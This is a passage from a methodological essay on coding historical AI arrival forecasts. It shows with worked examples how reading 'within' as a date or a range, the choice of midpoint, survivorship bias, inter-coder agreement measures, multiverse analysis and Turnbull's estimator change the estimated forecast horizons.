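jessicata generally filed a range under its last year. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes said that the next paradigm in AI would probably arrive in "5 to 25 years", and jessicata filed this under 2050. Andrew Ng, also an AI researcher, thought that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was "decades away or longer", and jessicata put this under 2045. Ng therefore appears to expect his milestone five years before Byrnes expects his, although Byrnes allowed for 2030 and Ng ruled out anything that soon. The essay *AI as Normal Technology* also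 said that AI would take "decades" to transform the economy and society, but jessicata filed it under 2035.

These headings are sensible reminders of when to revisit a forecast, but they would be misleading as forecast dates. For example, the 2026 heading includes the technology executive Bindu Reddy's view that true AGI was "at least 18 months away", next to several forecasts that it would arrive by the end of that year. Under the two-bound rule, Reddy's statement supports only a maxIY, while Byrnes's supports both bounds.

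Readers disputed at least two of the due dates. A user called Testingthewaters had predicted that a new line of research would produce a small model as good as GPT-4 "within 6 months". Taylor marked this false in the review of 2025. Testingthewaters replied that the original post gave a probability of about 75% and a deadline of February 1, 2026, so the forecast had not expired. Taylor moved the entry to 2026, but it still leaves out the probability.

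The other dispute was about when a decade starts. The research group Forethought had written that "a century of technological progress in a decade" was more likely than not, and Taylor filed this under 2035. A reader objected that Forethought meant the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is. Good's 1959 estimate of 20 years has the same ambiguity, since it could be a date or the length of a project. Taylor agreed with the reader and replaced the entry with Forethought's forecast that the largest AI training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before reaching their limits, "likely well within a decade from now". That decade starts in 2025, so the new entry could stay under 2035.

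## How each choice moves the distribution

Most of these disputes concern a single row, but a coding choice's effect on a whole collection depends on how many rows it changes and where those rows lie among the others. To illustrate this, the table gives the horizons, in years, of six statements from earlier sections. It counts Minsky's "generation" as 25 years and rounds midpoints down.

| Statement | End dates, arithmetic midpoints | Range readings, arithmetic midpoints | End dates, ratio midpoints |
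|---|---|---|---|
| Turing 1950, "in about fifty years' time" | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Simon 1960, "within twenty years" | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Good 1965, within the twentieth century | 35 | 17 | 35 |
| Minsky 1967, "within a generation" | 25 | 12 | 25 |
| McCarthy 1977, "five to 500 years" | 252 | 252 | 50 |
| Vinge 1993, 2005 to 2030 | 24 | 24 | 21 |
| **Median** | **30** | **20.5** | **30** |
| **Mean** | **67.7** | **60.8** | **33.5** |

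The range reading roughly halves the horizons of the three statements that use "within". Under the end-date reading, Minsky's 25 years and Good's 35 are the two middle values, so shortening them lowers the median by almost ten years. The mean hardly changes because the three statements lose only 41 of the 406 total years.

Switching to ratio midpoints takes 202 years off McCarthy's horizon and three off Vinge's, which halves the mean. The median does not change, because McCarthy's row stays in the upper half of the list and Vinge's stays in the lower half, leaving 25 and 35 as the middle values.

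The real collection behaved similarly. When AI Impacts changed the coding rule, the mean moved three times as far as the median. A single row has less influence there, since taking 202 years off McCarthy's horizon would lower the mean of 95 forecasts by about two years. How "within" is read can still matter just as much in a large collection as in a small one, because a larger collection usually has more statements that use the word.

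The choice of reading also changes which forecasts fall in the 16-to-25-year window. With end dates, they are Simon's, Minsky's and Vinge's, but with range readings, they are only Good's and Vinge's.

These six famous statements were chosen partly because they are hard to code. They illustrate the arithmetic, but their median is not an estimate of how far ahead forecasters usually look.

### Removing doubtful milestones

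Passing Turing's five-minute game requires much less than human-level AI, and Vinge's Singularity might not involve AI. A coder who wants only forecasts of human-level AI could reasonably remove both.

With end dates and arithmetic midpoints, removing Turing and Vinge leaves the median at 30 years, because Turing was above it and Vinge below. The mean rises from 68 years to 83, because McCarthy's 252 is now one of four values instead of one of six. With range readings, Turing and Vinge were both in the upper half, so removing them lowers the median from 20.5 years to 14.5.

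A stricter coder would also remove Minsky, who allowed that machines would still lack some human abilities. Good's forecast then becomes the median, at 35 years with the end-date reading or 17 with the range reading. Removing doubtful rows makes the milestone more consistent but also makes the result depend more on how the coder reads one word in Good's statement.

### Why failed forecasts have short horizons

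By 2012, the dates of 15 forecasts in the original collection had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala compared the horizons of these failed forecasts with those of the other groups they had graphed and saw an "uncanny similarity". They concluded that recent forecasts probably contained the same biases and errors as the failed ones.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why comparing failed forecasts with other forecasts is misleading. Forecasts with short horizons reach their deadlines first, so the failed group contains a disproportionate share of them.

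Suppose three people predict in 1980 when AI will arrive, three more do so in 1990, and three more in 2000. In each group, one person predicts it will take 10 years, one says 20 and one says 30. At the end of 2010 there is still no AI.

| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed in 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | Failed in 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 |
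| 2000 | Failed in 2010 | Open until 2020 | Open until 2030 |

The six failed forecasts have a mean horizon of 16.7 years, while the three open ones have a mean of 26.7. Someone comparing the two groups might think forecasters had become more cautious, although the horizons were the same every time.

Now suppose the failed forecasts did look like the whole collection. The failed group has three 10-year forecasts, two 20-year forecasts and one 30-year forecast. Nine new forecasts in 2010 would give the whole collection the same proportions only if six were for 10 years, three for 20 and none for 30. The new forecasters would have to be much more optimistic than the old ones. A close match between failed forecasts and all forecasts is therefore evidence that recent forecasts differ from older ones, the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

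The bias would disappear if the groups of forecasts were a century apart, because every old deadline would have passed before anyone made a new forecast. In the real collection, the typical horizon and the typical gap between forecasts are both around 20 years, so the bias could be large.

A fairer comparison sorts forecasts by when people made them, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts split them at the year 2000 and found similar horizons in both groups. The shares of earlier and later forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Armstrong and Sotala may therefore have been right that recent forecasters were repeating old habits, even though their comparison did not show it. But most of the forecasts came from the same two decades, so large differences would be surprising. Forecasters can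 also have good reasons for keeping the same horizon as time passes, as McCarthy would have if he thought a breakthrough was equally likely every year.

Coding can add to the bias. Suppose someone said in 1995 that AI would arrive "within thirty years". A coder who reads this as a range enters the midpoint, 2010, so by 2012 the statement counts as a failed 15-year forecast, even though the speaker's deadline was 2025.

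### Keeping the interval and fixing the rules

A coder can avoid some of these problems by recording the quotation with the shortest and longest horizons it allows. Simon's row would have 0 to 20 years, McCarthy's 5 to 500 and Vinge's 12 to 37. Anyone who wants a midpoint can calculate it later from the interval. Recording only the midpoint would lose the interval, because a horizon of 24 years might come from Vinge's range, from "within 48 years" or from a speaker who said 24.

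The coder should also write the rules down before applying them. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to testing how far results depend on researchers' choices, recommends publishing such decisions in advance, which is known as preregistration. This would stop a coder from choosing McCarthy's midpoint based on the result it gives. But a rule can be arbitrary even if the coder chose it honestly, and a preregistered study that uses one set of rules doesn't show what another set would have produced. Preregistration is also less effective for famous statements, because the people writing the rules probably already know which dates those rules will give.

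### Two coders and a measure of agreement

A second coder could have checked Armstrong's dates. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) say that a proper check requires two or more people to code the same items separately, using the same written instructions. The items should be a random sample of the collection, and the coders' skills should be common enough that other people could replace them.

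Ideally, coders would also not know who made each statement. Armstrong and Sotala suggested hiding the author's name when judging predictions by non-experts, so that a famous name would not make an argument seem better. This is harder with historical quotations, because coders need the paragraph around Simon's sentence to understand it, and anyone who knows the field will recognize the passage.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of rows on which the coders match, but it treats a difference of one year like a difference of 200. Krippendorff's alpha takes the size of each disagreement into account. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

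α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

With two coders, *D*ₒ is the average squared difference between the values they gave to the same statement. *D*ₑ is the average squared difference between all pairs of values in the pool, regardless of coder or statement. This is the disagreement to expect if the values had nothing to do with the statements. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often want at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

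Alpha has several versions for different kinds of data. The interval version uses the difference between two values, *c* − *k*. The ratio version divides that difference by the sum of the values, so the squared difference becomes ((*c* − *k*) / (*c* + *k*))². A disagreement between 10 and 20 years then counts as much as one between 100 and 200.

Suppose one coder uses end dates for the six statements and the other uses range readings, with arithmetic midpoints for both. They differ by 10 years on Simon, 18 on Good and 13 on Minsky, and agree on the other three. The interval version works out as follows:

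- *D*ₒ = (10² + 18² + 13²) / 6, or about 99.
- *D*ₑ is about 15,710, mostly because McCarthy's 252 is so far from everything else.
- Alpha is therefore 1 − 99 / 15,710, or about 0.99.

This looks almost perfect because the coders agree about one extreme row, which hides their disagreement by a factor of about two on half the statements. The table shows what happens without that row, and when the coders instead agree on end dates but use different midpoints.

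| What the coders disagree about | Alpha, interval version | Alpha, ratio version |
|---|---|---|
| The reading of "within" | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| The reading of "within", McCarthy left out | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Arithmetic or ratio midpoints | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The ratio version suits horizons better, because a ten-year disagreement matters more for a forecast of 20 years than for one of 250. Coders must calculate it from horizons, not calendar years. The difference between 2027 and 2229 is a tiny fraction of their sum, so using calendar years would make McCarthy's two midpoints look nearly identical.

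Neither version is very informative with only six rows. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how well a political challenger seemed to be doing. Alpha was 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. When they ignored the order of the ratings and counted only exact matches, alpha fell to 0.48. A study should therefore report which version it used and how uncertain the figure is.

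Coders can also agree and both be wrong. Artstein and Poesio's survey of coder agreement in computational linguistics, *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a coding scheme captures the truth. If the instructions tell two coders to enter any percentage as the speaker's confidence, both will enter 70% for Turing. Their alpha will be high even though both rows misrepresent his forecast.

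### Running every defensible combination

When two readings are both reasonable, the coder can analyze the data under each. A multiverse analysis does this for every defensible combination of choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: listing the decisions, finding reasonable alternatives for each, removing combinations that make no sense, and running the analysis for all the rest.

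For the six statements, the decisions could be:

- whether "within" means an end date or a range;
- whether to use arithmetic or ratio midpoints;
- whether a generation lasts 20, 25 or 30 years;
- whether to keep Turing and Vinge;
- whether to keep McCarthy, who may have been refusing to forecast.

This gives 48 combinations, but the 12 that pair the range reading with ratio midpoints don't work. A ratio midpoint is the square root of the product of the range's two ends, so a range that starts at zero years always has a midpoint of zero. "Within twenty years" and "within a thousand years" would both become forecasts of AI on the day the statement was made. Starting the range at one year instead would give "within twenty years" a midpoint of about 4.5 years, and starting it at three months would give about 2.2 years.

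Another three combinations are duplicates, because the type of midpoint makes no difference when the coder drops both the McCarthy and Vinge statements. That leaves 33 different runs. The table groups the results by which statements the coder keeps, with means rounded to whole years.

| Statements kept | Median, end dates | Median, range readings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 28–32.5 | 20.5 | 33–34 or 61–69 |
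| Without Turing and Vinge | 27.5–32.5 | 13.5–16 | 31–34 or 72–84 |
| Without McCarthy | 21–30 | 17 | 22–32 |
| Without all three | 20–30 | 10–15 | 12–28 |

The median ranges from 10 to 32.5 years, mostly because of how "within" is read. It is at least 20 years when "within" is read as an end date and at most 20.5 when it is read as a range. The mean depends mainly on McCarthy's horizon. It is above 60 years in the 12 runs that set this horizon to 252 years, and below 35 in the other 21. Changing the length of a generation, the most obvious ambiguity in Minsky's sentence, never moves the median by more than ten years.

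A coder with limited time should therefore look for evidence about what speakers meant by "within" before trying to measure a generation more precisely.

Multiverse analyses of published studies have had very different outcomes. Linde and colleagues reran a study that had found that news outlets covered China more if their country imported more from it. They used 144 combinations of choices, including other measures of a country's distance from China. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, although some estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reran a software-engineering study in 3,072 ways. Only six of these matched all the original results, and in about a third, at least one result pointed in the opposite direction.

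The share of runs that give a certain result is not the probability that the result is true. End dates account for 21 of the 33 runs above only because they work with both kinds of midpoint. A coder could raise that share by adding more choices that work only with end dates. Linde and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which combinations to include gives researchers another way to influence the outcome, and they recommend preregistering that decision too.

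The options also have to measure the same thing. Short and colleagues distinguish methods that are defensible on their own from methods that are interchangeable. For example, one common way to score a memory test might measure overall accuracy, while another measures the ability to tell old items from new ones. Both are defensible, but a difference between their results doesn't show that either result is fragile. Likewise, a collection of milestones that includes Turing's five-minute game measures something different from one that covers only human-level AI, so it is better to report the lines of the table separately than to combine all 33 runs.

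### Estimating from intervals without midpoints

Statisticians can also estimate a distribution directly from intervals, without choosing a point inside each one. Medical researchers often need to do this. If a patient tests negative at one clinic visit and positive at the next, the infection happened at an unknown time in between. The standard method for such interval-censored data is Turnbull's estimator, published in 1976.

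The two-bound rule already produces data in this form, because a speaker's median lies between the maxIY and the minPY. If one bound is missing, the interval is open on that side. For example, "Not by 2080", said in 2000, means a horizon of 80 years or more. AI Impacts calculated a separate median for each bound, but Turnbull's estimator can use both bounds together and include people who gave only one.

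The intervals for the six statements are 0 to 20 years (Simon), 0 to 25 (Minsky), 0 to 35 (Good), 5 to 500 (McCarthy), 12 to 37 (Vinge) and exactly 50 (Turing).

The first part finds where the probability can go. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) shows that it only needs to go into spans that start at the lower end of one interval and finish at the upper end of the same or another interval, with no other endpoint in between. Moving probability into these spans from elsewhere never makes the data less likely. This data has only two such spans, 12 to 20 years and exactly 50 years.

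The second part divides the probability between them, using a repeated calculation that *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) sets out:

- Start by giving each span half the probability.
- Assign each statement to the spans that fit inside its interval. Simon, Minsky, Good and Vinge go to 12–20 years and Turing goes to 50. McCarthy's interval contains both spans, so his statement is split in half.
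- Add up the shares. The 12–20 span now has 4.5 of the six statements, or 75%.
- Split McCarthy's statement again in the new proportions, 75% to 25%, and recalculate. The share rises to 79.2%, then 79.9%, and settles at 80%.

The estimate therefore gives 80% to horizons of 12 to 20 years and 20% to a horizon of 50 years. McCarthy's statement doesn't affect the result, which seems right because he ruled out so little. Counting a generation as 20, 25 or 30 years makes no difference either, because Minsky's interval contains the 12-to-20-year span in each case.

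The method does not determine how the probability is spread within the 12–20 year span. *Semiparametric estimation of GLMs with interval-censored covariates via an augmented Turnbull estimator* (2026) notes that, for a related estimator, the data do not determine the shape of the distribution inside such spans. The median could therefore be anywhere from 12 to 20 years, and the mean from about 20 to 26.

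Loots and Coolen (2026), in *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data*, propose a way to allow for small samples. With six statements, one part of their method leaves one seventh of the probability free to fall anywhere. A seventh statement of the same kind would then have a 69% to 83% chance of a horizon of up to about 20 years. The other part can only widen this range.

Turnbull's estimator has a more serious problem with forecasts, because it assumes that the intervals were set independently of the hidden values. This is plausible for clinic visits if doctors schedule them without knowing when a patient will fall ill. But forecasters choose intervals to fit what they believe. Someone who expects AI in 15 years may say "within twenty years", and someone who expects it in 80 may say "within a century". The estimator places Good's median between 12 and 20 years because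 that is where his interval overlaps the others. If he had expected a machine that soon, he might well have named a deadline earlier than the end of the century.

It also treats the intervals as limits on each speaker's median. That works for "within twenty years" if the speaker thought AI would probably arrive by then. But McCarthy and Vinge were describing when the event might happen, not their own medians. If Vinge thought there was a large chance the Singularity would never happen, his median could be later than 2030, outside the interval.

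Even if all these assumptions held, the estimator could not correct a wrong milestone. The 20% share at 50 years comes entirely from Turing, whose date was for the five-minute game. For human-level AI, his forecast supports only a lower bound, so his interval should be 50 years or more. The table compares counting his forecast as exactly 50 years, counting it as 50 years or more, and leaving it out.

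| Turing's row | Estimated distribution | Possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 years | 80% at 12–20 years, 20% at 50 | 20–26 years |
| 50 years or more | 80% at 12–20 years, 20% at 50–500 | 20–116 years |
| Left out | 100% at 12–20 years | 12–20 years |

The upper limit of 500 years in the middle row comes from McCarthy, whose range affects the result again once Turing's has no upper limit. The calculation works equally well in all three cases, so the coder has to choose among them by reading what Turing wrote.
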